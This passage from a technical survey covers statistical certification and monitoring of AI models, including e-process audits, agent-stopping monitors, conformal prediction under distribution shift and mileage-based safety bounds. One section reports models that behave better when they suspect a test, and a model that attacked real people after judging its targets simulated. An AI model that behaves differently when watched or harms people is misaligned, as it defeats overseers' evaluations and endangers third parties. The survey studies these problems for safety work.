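- The *model's hypothesis* is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found one.
- The *auditor's hypothesis* is that within a budget of m cases, the auditor's strategy will settle on groups below the bar. Rejecting it means that the model has passed this audit.

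To test the hypothesis that the model has no failure mode, the auditor picks a group, draws a case from it and bets that the model will get it wrong. Suppose the required accuracy is 85% and the auditor bets as if accuracy were 50%. A wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.50/0.15, or 3.3, and a right answer by 0.50/0.85, or 0.59, so three wrong answers in a row turn $1 into more than $20. If no failure mode exists, the auditor cannot expect to profit from any choice of groups. Turning $1 into $20 therefore shows that a failure mode exists, with at most a 5% risk of error.

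Zhou and colleagues improve this bet in two ways. One version estimates the accuracy from earlier cases instead of fixing it at 50%. The other divides the starting dollar among bets that begin at different times, so that losses while the auditor is still searching do not use up all the money.

The auditor's hypothesis is harder to test, because an auditor who has found nothing so far might still succeed on the next case. Zhou and colleagues prove that before case m, no valid test can reject this hypothesis with probability above the permitted error rate, even when the hypothesis is false. The second bet, that the model will answer correctly, therefore starts at case m. With a budget of 40 cases and a bar of 85%, a model needs at least 19 correct answers from case 40 on, so it cannot pass before case 58. The two tests need no Bonferroni correction, because at most one of the hypotheses can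 be true.

In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA dataset and simulated a model that was weak in chemistry. The required accuracy was 85%, and the model's accuracy in chemistry ranged from 25–40% in the worst version to 60–77% in the mildest. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 cases. An automated auditor that learned from each answer did less well than that, but it found the weakness more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. When the model had no weakness, none of the methods reported one.

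The second experiment audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold. The adaptive auditor sampled the weak categories more often, although it had no advance information about which they were. The correlation between how often it sampled a category and the system's accuracy in that category was −0.84.

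About 20 cases can be enough for a conclusion because the failures are common. An accuracy below 85% means a failure rate above 15%, and a few wrong answers are strong evidence of that. No method could establish a failure rate below 0.1% from 20 cases.

A passed audit is also much weaker than a certificate of robustness. Formally, it shows only that at some point from case m on, the auditor was testing a group that met the bar. The model may have no failure mode, or the auditor may have been bad at finding one. In the first experiment, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed models that had a weakness.

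To conclude that no failure mode exists, Zhou and colleagues assume that the auditor's strategy is *asymptotically consistent*, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the accuracy of the groups the auditor selects eventually converges to a value below the bar. Under this assumption, they prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as m approaches infinity. Error control in each test holds for finite samples, but the inference from "passed this audit" to "robust" holds only asymptotically, and the theorem gives no budget at which it becomes safe. Simple strategies, such as random sampling combined with a model that predicts accuracy, can meet the assumption and still be far too slow for a budget of 40 cases.

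### Monitoring the failure rate after release

After release, the operator can run the same bets in reverse. The hypothesis is now that the failure rate is still acceptable, and the operator raises an alarm when the evidence against it reaches 20. Suppose the limit is 1% and the operator bets on a rate of 3%. For each randomly sampled and labelled conversation, a failure multiplies the evidence by 3 and a pass multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the rate is 3% from the start, the alarm comes after roughly 260 labelled conversations on average. If the rate never exceeds 1%, the probability of a false alarm over the system's whole life is at most 5%.

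A monitor like this reacts slowly to a rise in failures if the system worked well at first. After 5,000 labelled conversations at a failure rate of 0.5%, the operator's money has typically shrunk to about e⁻⁷⁴ dollars. If the rate then jumps to 3%, the alarm takes about 5,900 more conversations. The operator can shorten this delay by dividing the dollar among bets that start at different times, as in the audits. If one cent goes on a new bet each week for 100 weeks, the bet that starts when the rate jumps must grow 2,000-fold to raise the alarm, which takes roughly 610 labelled conversations. The probability of a false alarm over the 100 weeks is still at most 5%.

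Valentin tested an e-process alarm meant to go off when a simulated robot became overconfident about its position. The robot tracked its own position while a small drift pushed it off course. Out of 20 runs of 500 steps at each drift level, the alarm went off in none with half the baseline drift, 3 with the baseline drift and 9 with twice the baseline. The median time to the alarm in those 9 runs was 143 steps. The missed detections show that a limit on false alarms does not ensure that the monitor will detect a real problem.

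Labels often arrive late. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, describes a "blind period" between a decision and its outcome, which lasts days or weeks for card fraud and can last years in medicine. A delay alone does not invalidate an e-process, because the operator can update the evidence when each label arrives. But the alarm comes late by at least the length of the delay. The false-alarm guarantee can also fail if the delay depends on the outcome. For example, if customers report fraud within days but the operator counts a payment as genuine only after three months, the early labels will contain far too many frauds. A simple solution is to wait until every case in a batch is old enough to have a label before using any of them.

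Operators can watch other signals in the meantime, such as changes in the inputs or in the model's scores. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) lists several such methods, including one that replaces missing labels with a learned predictor of errors. Solozobov tested such signals on about 590,000 card transactions with simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The signals detected every change that affected the inputs. They missed changes in how the inputs related to fraud when the inputs themselves looked the same, which no method can detect without labels. This gap is serious where fraudsters deliberately imitate normal customers.

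### Stopping an agent partway through a task

A monitor can also follow a single task and stop an agent that is likely to fail. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, start from a *verifier*, a model that scores the agent's work after each action. The hypothesis is that the task will succeed. After each action, the monitor computes

(probability of the scores so far if the task will fail) / (probability of the same scores if it will succeed).

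If these probabilities were known exactly, the ratio would be an e-process. By Ville's inequality, stopping the agent when the ratio reaches 1/α would interrupt at most a fraction α of successful tasks, however many actions they took.

The probabilities are unknown in practice, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with classifiers trained on past tasks. An estimated ratio can have an expected value above one on successful tasks, in which case the limit of 1/α no longer guarantees the false-alarm rate. To fix this, they record the highest ratio reached by each task in a separate calibration set of successful tasks. They then use the binomial distribution to choose a limit that, with high probability, few future successful tasks will exceed. This restores a finite-sample guarantee for i.i.d. tasks, however poor the estimates are. For a 5% false-alarm rate, their settings need at least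 116 successful calibration tasks, because with fewer the monitor never raises an alarm.

The tests of the method used six datasets and three agents. The table gives results at a permitted false-alarm rate of 40% for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts to answer.

| Monitor | False alarms on successful tasks | Failing tasks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
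| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's limit | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier score with a calibrated limit | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator caught the most failures among the methods that kept to the false-alarm limit. On the MATH dataset, stopping tasks early used 84% of the original tokens and kept 86% of the original accuracy. But a false-alarm rate of 40% would be far too high for most products. Even at 5%, a service with 10,000 successful tasks a day could interrupt 500 of them, because the guarantee applies to each task separately.

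In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) ask whether the ratio's benefit justifies the added complexity. Their simpler monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a single limit. They set the limit on a calibration set, using either conformal risk control for an average guarantee or an upper confidence bound for a high-probability one. On mathematics problems with Mistral-7B as the agent, E-valuator with the uncorrected limit of 1/α exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate at targets of 5% and 10%. The calibrated version of E-valuator and both versions of the simpler monitor stayed within the permitted rate.

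The simple monitors also caught about as many failures as the calibrated E-valuator, and did so earlier, typically about halfway through the answer. This seems to contradict Sadhuka and colleagues, whose single-limit monitor did much worse than the ratio. The two papers used different verifiers, and combining all the scores so far into a ratio helps less when each score is already accurate. The papers also measured speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues averaged only over the failures that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult failures late can look slower.

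The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of statistics. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitors using a dedicated verifier caught over 90% of Mistral's wrong answers, while monitors using the model's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation, caught about half. In conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies, a general-purpose safety classifier limited every monitor to catching less than 80%.

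For safety, limiting missed failures is often more important than limiting false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues limit missed failures by calibrating on failed tasks instead of successful ones, though this causes more false alarms when the target is strict. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that swapping E-valuator's two hypotheses would also limit missed failures, although Schirmer and colleagues argue that E-valuator cannot do this. Both approaches need labelled failures, which may take a very long time to collect from a model that rarely fails.

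## What survives when deployment differs from the test

A certifier has to decide whether to release a model before monitoring can detect failures in deployment. The trials come from a test distribution that rarely matches deployment, so to extend the certificate beyond the test, the certifier has to assume a limit on the shift between the two distributions.

### Two ways to limit the shift

Suppose a test of 1,000 clean trials has put a model's failure rate below 0.3% at 95% confidence. Let P(x) be the share of use x in the test, Q(x) its share in deployment, and f(x) the probability that the model fails on it. If f(x) is the same in both settings, the failure rates are

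p = Σ P(x) f(x) in the test, and q = Σ Q(x) f(x) in deployment.

One possible assumption is that no use is more than five times as common in deployment as in the test. Then Q(x) is at most 5P(x) for every use, so

q = Σ Q(x) f(x) ≤ 5 Σ P(x) f(x) = 5p,

and the upper bound on the deployment failure rate is 1.5%. The assumption puts a cap of 5 on the *density ratio*, Q(x)/P(x). The bound is reached when every failure belongs to a use that has become five times as common.

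Another possible assumption limits the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The difference between the failure rates is

q − p = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) f(x).

Since f(x) lies between 0 and 1, this is at most the sum of the positive differences Q(x) − P(x), which equals the total variation distance. If the distance is 0.05, the upper bound is 0.3% + 5% = 5.3%. Both derivations are arithmetic and add no sampling error, so the 95% confidence still holds if the assumption is true.

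The second bound is much worse because the shift adds to the failure rate instead of multiplying it. A distance of 0.05 allows 5% of deployment to be uses that never occur in the test, and the model might fail on all of them. Further testing can shrink the 0.3% but not the 5%. With the density-ratio cap, further testing shrinks the whole bound, and about 5,000 clean trials would bring the test bound down to 0.06% and the deployment bound to 0.3%.

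The density-ratio cap can hold even when the total variation distance is large, so it is not simply a stricter assumption. If deployment consists entirely of uses that made up a fifth of the test, the ratio never exceeds 5, but the total variation distance is 0.8. However, the cap rules out new uses, because a use that never occurs in the test has an infinite ratio, however rare it is in deployment. Launching the product in an untested language would therefore break the cap.

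Neither limit is easy to check. Two samples of 1,000 prompts may have no prompt in common even if they come from the same distribution, so comparing them does not give a useful upper limit on the shift. The tester can sort prompts into a few categories and compare how often each one occurs, but must assume that the distribution of prompts within each category has not changed.

### Reweighting for changed inputs

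A tester who knows how the inputs have changed can correct for the change. The usual assumption is *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to each input, and the model's behaviour on it, stay the same. The tester weights each trial by w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), and the average of the weighted failures is then an unbiased estimate of the deployment failure rate.

Reweighting costs precision. Suppose billing disputes make up 100 of 1,000 test conversations but half of deployment. Each dispute gets a weight of 5 and every other conversation a weight of 0.56. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

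(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which is 360 here.

This figure is unsafe for a test with no failures. Putting 360 trials into the exact formula gives an upper bound of 0.83%. But a model that fails on 2.9% of disputes and nothing else passes all 1,000 trials 5.5% of the time, and its deployment failure rate is 1.45%. A tester who reported 0.83% after every test with no failures would be wrong more often than 95% confidence allows. The valid bound is 1.5%, the same as the cap of 5 gives alone, because the undetected failures could all be on disputes.

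Rejection sampling gives an exact bound even when there are failures. The tester keeps each trial with probability w(x)/5, which retains every dispute and a random ninth of the other conversations. The 200 or so remaining trials are independent draws from the deployment distribution, so the binomial bound applies. Testing 400 more disputes is a better remedy. With 500 clean trials of each kind, the bound returns to 0.3%.

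Split conformal prediction, which uses the scores of calibration examples to set a cut-off, also has a weighted version. Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès and Aaditya Ramdas introduced it in 2019. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, give the formula. For a new input x, calibration score i counts for a share

wᵢ / (Σ wⱼ + w(x))

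of the total, and the new input's own share, w(x) / (Σ wⱼ + w(x)), counts as an infinite score. The cut-off is the lowest score at which the running total reaches 1 − α. If the weights are exact and only the inputs have shifted, average coverage is at least 1 − α at any sample size.

In the earlier example of routing customers' messages, nine calibration scores and an accepted error rate of 20% gave a cut-off of 0.60. Suppose the messages with the two highest scores, 0.60 and 0.85, are complaints, and the ratio of complaints to other messages is three times as high in deployment. Each complaint then has three times the weight of another message. For a new message that is not a complaint, the running total of the weights is 10/14, or 71%, at 0.60 and 13/14, or 93%, at 0.85. The total must reach 80%, so the cut-off rises to 0.85, and the prediction set contains every department with a probability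 of at least 15%. If complaints had four times the weight, the running total for a new complaint would reach only 15/19, or 79%, at the highest score, so the cut-off would be infinite and the set would contain every department.

### When the weights are estimates

Testers rarely know the weights. If they have unlabelled prompts from deployment, they can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish these from test prompts. Suppose the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each. If it gives a prompt an 80% chance of coming from deployment, the odds are 4 to 1, so the prompt's estimated weight is 4. The finite-sample guarantee of weighted conformal prediction does not cover errors in these estimates.

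Lin and colleagues consider it infeasible to estimate density ratios directly from text, so they convert each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and train the classifier on those. Even so, a new prompt can have such a large weight that its prediction set contains every answer. They therefore replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, which gives a single cut-off for all deployment prompts. For a 90% target, this cut-off is still infinite if the effective sample size is below nine.

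The experiments used multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, calibrating on one of 17 subjects and testing on another, for 272 ordered pairs of subjects on each of 16 language models. With standard conformal prediction and a 90% target, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half the pairs fell short. The new method raised the median coverage of every model and made low coverage much less common, but its prediction sets were modestly larger.

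The method's guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 90% minus a term that depends on how far the scores shift between the two subjects. The theorem holds at every sample size, but the tester cannot calculate the term without labelled answers from deployment. The method is a sensible way to reduce errors under shift, but it cannot by itself support a certificate of 90% coverage.

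### When the mix of labels changes

In *label shift*, some labels become more or less common, while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. For example, harmful requests might rise from 1% to 5% of traffic after a news event, while the kinds of harmful request stay the same.

Separate bounds for each label remain valid under this kind of shift. The earlier guardrail bound, a miss rate of at most 1% after 299 blocked harmful cases, still holds when harmful requests become more common. Under that bound, missed harmful requests make up at most 0.01% of traffic before the event and 0.05% after it.

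The operator can also estimate the new mix from the guardrail's own flags. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. If it now flags 6.4% of all traffic, the share of harmful requests is

(6.4% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 5%.

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula used to correct judges. In the finite-sample version, the operator puts exact bounds on all three rates and divides the permitted error among them. The estimate fails if the harmful requests themselves change, because the 90% may no longer be right.

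Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested several kinds of shift on language models that choose from a fixed list of options. A test that compared the mix of predicted labels with its usual mix detected 95% to 99% of label shifts that were missed by detectors based on the model's confidence or the inputs.

Saeed and colleagues also let the models decline to answer, aiming for an error rate of at most 10% on the questions they did answer. They chose the cut-off with Learn then Test at 90% confidence. On shifted data, the error rate exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 9 to 14 for a rule based on conformal prediction sets. Without shift, the 90% confidence level would allow about 2.7 such failures on average. They state that no guarantee is possible for shifts absent from the calibration data, so these counts are evidence only about the shifts tested.

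### Worst-case bounds and refusals

A tester can ask for a guarantee that holds for every distribution in a stated set, instead of estimating the shift. The density-ratio cap and the total variation limit each define such a set, and both work with conformal prediction. To keep errors below 10% in deployment, the developer calibrates for an error rate of 2% if the cap is 5, or 5% if the total variation limit is 0.05. These guarantees are finite-sample because the limit on the shift is assumed rather than estimated. They can also be useless. If the target is 1%, a total variation limit of 0.05 exceeds it, and only a system that always returns every answer can meet the target.

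*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies how often such caution leads to a refusal. The certificate would guarantee that, in deployment, at most a given share of the returned answers are wrong and the system answers at least a given share of questions. The tester has labelled examples from the test distribution and unlabelled questions from deployment, and assumes covariate shift with a cap on the density ratio.

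The method divides inputs into categories before looking at the data and assumes that every input in a category has the same weight. For each candidate cut-off, it bounds the weighted error rate and the share answered, allowing for errors in the weights. If no cut-off meets both requirements, the method issues no certificate.

They compared several methods in 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 datasets in each.

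| Method | Settings with any certificate | Settings with significantly too many false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 583 | 0 |
| Estimated weights, with an allowance for error | 8 | 0 |
| Worst case over a set of weights | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Estimates treated as exact | 1,024 | 662 |

The comparison puts weighted conformal prediction at a disadvantage, because it was not designed to give both guarantees. It does show that accounting for error in estimated weights can require many more examples. In one setting, the method with exact weights needed 16,384 examples to issue a certificate every time, and the method with estimated weights needed 1,048,576. Liu and colleagues caution that the two methods also differ in other ways, so the 64-fold gap overstates the effect of estimating the weights. The method with estimated weights also needs more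 examples as the number of categories grows. With about a million examples, it issued a certificate every time with 4 categories, 72% of the time with 8, and never with 16 or more.

If the tester knows only the cap on the density ratio, more data may never be enough to certify a good system. Liu and colleagues prove this for a requirement of at most 50% errors and at least 50% of questions answered. At every sample size, there is a case in which the system comfortably meets both limits but any valid method fails to certify it at least half the time. The categories are therefore essential, but they add an assumption that may be false without the data showing it. In a simulation where weights and failure rates varied together within categories, the method issued false certificates.

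Liu and colleagues also tried the method on real questions. They calibrated on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and used NewsQA, a set about news stories, to represent deployment. To be certified, a model had to answer at least 60% of questions with at most 10% of its answers wrong. The method certified no model in 2,000 runs, half of them with Llama-3-8B and half with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Based on the NewsQA labels, this seems right, since at a 10% error rate Llama could have answered only about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek about 21%. When the testers treated their estimates as exact, they certified Llama in 99.9% of runs, even though about 28% of its answers were wrong.

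### Coverage without exchangeability

Some shifts are gradual, and recent data are then more relevant than old data. In 2023 Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani proved how much coverage conformal prediction can lose when the data are not exchangeable. The developer chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration example without looking at the data, and the new case gets a weight of 1. Coverage is then at least

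1 − α − Σ πᵢ dᵢ,

where πᵢ is example i's share of the total weight, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the full list of scores and the same list with example i and the new case swapped. If the examples are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example i and the new case. Exchangeable data have dᵢ = 0, which restores the usual guarantee.

Suppose a developer labels one conversation a day for 1,000 days, and the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 in total variation each day. With equal weights and a 90% target, coverage could fall by about 10 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees only about 80%. If each conversation has 1% less weight than the next day's, the loss is at most about 2 points, so coverage is at least about 88%. This weighting reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 conversations to about 200.

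The theorem holds for finite samples, but it relies on an assumed speed of drift. The loss is also additive, so it causes the same difficulty as total variation did above. Adding two percentage points matters little for a 10% error rate but makes a certificate for 0.3% useless.

### Adaptive conformal inference

An operator who learns the correct answer after each use can correct the cut-off continually instead of predicting the shift. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed this method, *adaptive conformal inference*, in 2021. The operator replaces the fixed error rate α with a working value αₜ and updates it after each use:

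αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ).

Here eₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which makes the next sets larger. A set that contains the correct answer raises αₜ slightly.

Adding up the updates over T uses gives

number of errors = αT + (α₁ − αₜ₌ₜₒₜₐₗ)/γ,

 where αₜ₌ₜₒₜₐₗ stands for the working value after the last update. Once the working value reaches zero or below, the prediction set contains every answer and cannot be wrong, so the value never falls below −γ. The number of errors is therefore at most αT + (α₁ + γ)/γ. With a 10% target, a starting value of 10% and a step size of 0.01, there are at most 1,011 errors in 10,000 uses. This holds for any sequence of inputs, with no assumption about the shift.

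The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a system can meet it and still always be wrong for one group. The method also becomes impractical at low targets. With a target of 0.3%, an error made when the working value is near zero is followed by about 330 uses in a row in which the set contains every possible answer. The method needs labels to arrive promptly for as long as the system runs. It is a good way to control a system after release, but a certifier cannot use it to predict before release how often the system will give a useful answer.

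### The same model with different settings

A model's settings can change even when the inputs and labels stay the same. An operator might store the weights with fewer bits to save memory, or change the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable words. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measures how such changes affect conformal prediction.

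Temperature matters because it changes the scores, even though the model ranks the answers in the same order at every temperature. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 20% and a wrong answer 80% at temperature 1. The correct answer gets 33% at temperature 2 and 6% at temperature 0.5. If the score is one minus the probability, the correct answer scores 0.67 at temperature 2 and 0.94 at 0.5. A cut-off of 0.80 that the developer calibrated at temperature 2 would include the correct answer at that temperature but exclude it at 0.5.

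Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice or classification questions. Their 12 configurations combined three number formats (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit nf4) with temperatures of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. In the main experiment, the deployed model always used nf4 at temperature 0.5, and the target was 90% coverage. The table gives coverage averaged over the eight models for three of the datasets.

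| Dataset | Calibrated with the deployed settings | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst of the 11 other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the wrong settings could raise the error rate from about 10% to almost 50%, with no change in the questions or the model's training. On the fourth dataset, MobileActions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, but coverage under the worst setting fell below it for six of the eight models.

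Both temperature and number format affected coverage. Low temperature in deployment was consistently the riskiest case. When the deployed model kept the 4-bit format and the results were averaged over its four temperatures, coverage on MMLU-Pro was 84.2% on average and 71.9% at worst. Worst-case coverage in that experiment also varied greatly between models, from 22% to 89% on DBpedia-14. Some mismatches raised coverage above the target. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that predicted the size or direction of the error.

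Pooling calibration data from all 12 configurations still gave only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro. Pooling guarantees average coverage over a stable mix of configurations, but the deployed model used only one. A stricter method calibrates each configuration separately and uses the highest of the 12 cut-offs. Its finite-sample guarantee holds for every configuration on the list, without any estimate of which one is in use. The method restored coverage in nearly all cases, but its prediction sets are larger than necessary whenever the deployed configuration needs a lower cut-off.

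Doula and Mühlhäuser studied small models and questions with a fixed list of answers, so the size of the effect may differ for larger models that write free text. The basic problem applies to any certificate, because changing the settings changes the failure probability f(x) itself. A density-ratio cap on the inputs does not cover that change. When the operator knows the deployed settings, the simplest remedy is to rerun the same labelled questions under those settings and recalibrate.

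### Shift that the test itself causes

A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. The trials then do not sample its behaviour in deployment, even when the prompts come from real conversations.

Suppose a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure but suspects a test in 95% of them, and that this suspicion changes its behaviour. If it never suspects a test in deployment, only the other 50 trials provide evidence about deployment, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 5.8%. If it suspected a test in every trial, the trials would provide no bound on the failure rate in deployment.

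There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The earlier Fable 5.1 took a shortcut in 57% of runs without that line and 53% with it. This was one task, chosen because it had produced cheating, and peralice calls the work very tentative. If the effect were general, testing Fable 5.2 with an obvious test prompt would underestimate its rate of cheating by a factor of about five.

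Anthropic, Claude's developer, audited its models with tools that read their internal states. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts were scored as cases in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This matters for certification because a certifier needs the size of the change to correct the bound. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models' awareness of tests has also risen, from almost none to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

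Suspecting that a situation is not real can also make a model behave worse. During a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that the setting is not real. For a certificate, this means counting such trials as failures, because excluding them would assume that the model can reliably tell a simulation from reality.

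Testers can measure part of the effect of a model suspecting a test by adding a cue about testing to a random half of the trials, as long as failures are common enough to compare. With no failures in 1,000 trials of each kind, the two failure rates could still differ by about 0.3 percentage points. The comparison also measures only the effect of the cue, since the model may suspect a test in both halves. More directly, testers can release the model to a small group of users and label a random sample of their conversations. The exact bound then applies to real use by that group, but extending it to other users again requires an assumption about shift. The labels must also catch the failures, and this may become harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-deployment testing that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

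### Users who look for failures

With adversarial users, the shift depends on the model's weaknesses. These users search for inputs that cause failures, then repeat and share them. An input that was extremely rare in the test can become common, so no density-ratio cap is credible for this part of the traffic.

If adversarial users account for at most a share ε of deployment and the rest resembles the test, the failure rate is at most (1 − ε)p + ε, where p is the upper bound from the test. With ε = 1% and p = 0.3%, this is about 1.3%, of which 1 percentage point comes from the adversarial share. To bound that share's failure rate more tightly, the tester needs a separate certificate in which each trial is a whole attempt by an attacker with stated skills, tools and time. That certificate covers only the kinds of attacker tested, and new methods of attack would require another test.

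The table summarises which shifts each method covers. The last column applies when the tester has to estimate the shift from data.

| Method | Changed inputs | Changed mix of labels | Changed settings | Reaction to tests, or adversarial users | Still finite-sample if the shift is estimated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density-ratio cap | Yes | If the cap includes labels | No | No | Only for categories fixed in advance |
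| Total variation limit | Yes | If the limit includes labels | If the limit includes outcomes | If the limit includes outcomes | Only for categories fixed in advance |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Yes | No | No | No | Only for fixed categories, with an allowance for error in the weights |
| Separate bound for each label | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, with exact bounds on the rates used |
| Highest cut-off over listed settings | No | No | Yes | No | No estimate needed |
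| Non-exchangeable conformal prediction | With a loss of coverage | With a loss of coverage | With a loss of coverage | With a loss of coverage | No, because the loss is unknown |
| Adaptive conformal inference | On long-run average | On long-run average | On long-run average | On long-run average | No estimate needed, but labels must keep arriving |

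## Failures too rare to observe in testing

Direct testing cannot confirm very low failure rates. Confirming civil aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour at 95% confidence, for example, would take about three billion failure-free hours, or over 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Testers can sometimes confirm lower rates by using more than a count of failures, such as engineering evidence, near misses or the probabilities that a language model computes for its own output. Most of these methods add an assumption that the test cannot check.

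### How many miles would show that a car is safe

In 2013, US road traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their fatality rate is no higher. They treated each mile as an independent trial, so the zero-failure formula applies:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

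Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. They also calculated the distances needed for two harder tasks and for less serious events.

| Task, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than human drivers', with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
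| Estimate a rate equal to human drivers' to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a rate 20% lower than human drivers' is lower, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies, and even then they would not show that the cars are 20% safer than people. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. A fleet with half the human fatality rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

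When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Their successor, Waymo, had reached 271 million driverless miles by September 2026 (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026) and was adding about 50 million a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). At that pace, reaching 11 billion miles would take about another 55 years.

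Even without a death, the total would be weak evidence about the cars now on the road, because it combines many versions of the software. It also covers only the roads and conditions the cars have met. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the US in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to intervene.

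Crashes are common enough to measure directly. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. A few million miles would be enough to detect a difference that large. Extending the result to deaths requires assuming that fatal crashes fall in proportion to all crashes.

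### What failure-free operation adds to earlier evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. In a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a software-reliability researcher says it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the claims engineers could already make. Any developer would take many precautions, and these justify some confidence before the first mile. The researcher still finds mileage-only calculations useful because people continue to claim great safety on far too little evidence.

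*Conservative Bayesian inference* quantifies this idea. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior distribution for the failure rate, which is hard to justify for rates near one in 100 million. The conservative version needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is at most ε", and uses the least favourable prior consistent with it.

Let θ be the engineers' confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let the threshold τ be higher than ε. After n failure-free trials, the probability that the rate is at most τ is at least

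θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − τ)ⁿ].

The least favourable prior puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε, because a clean run is less likely at ε than at any lower rate. It puts the remaining probability on a rate just above τ, where an unacceptable car is most likely to have a clean run.

The next table takes the human fatality rate as the threshold and a tenth of it as ε.

| Confidence beforehand that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death to be 95% confident of matching human drivers |
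|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The saving is large only if the engineers were already confident that the rate is well below the threshold. If they are 90% sure that the car matches human drivers and can say nothing more, ε equals τ and the formula gives 90% however far the car drives. This is because the least favourable prior puts good and bad cars at almost the same rate, so no amount of driving can distinguish them.

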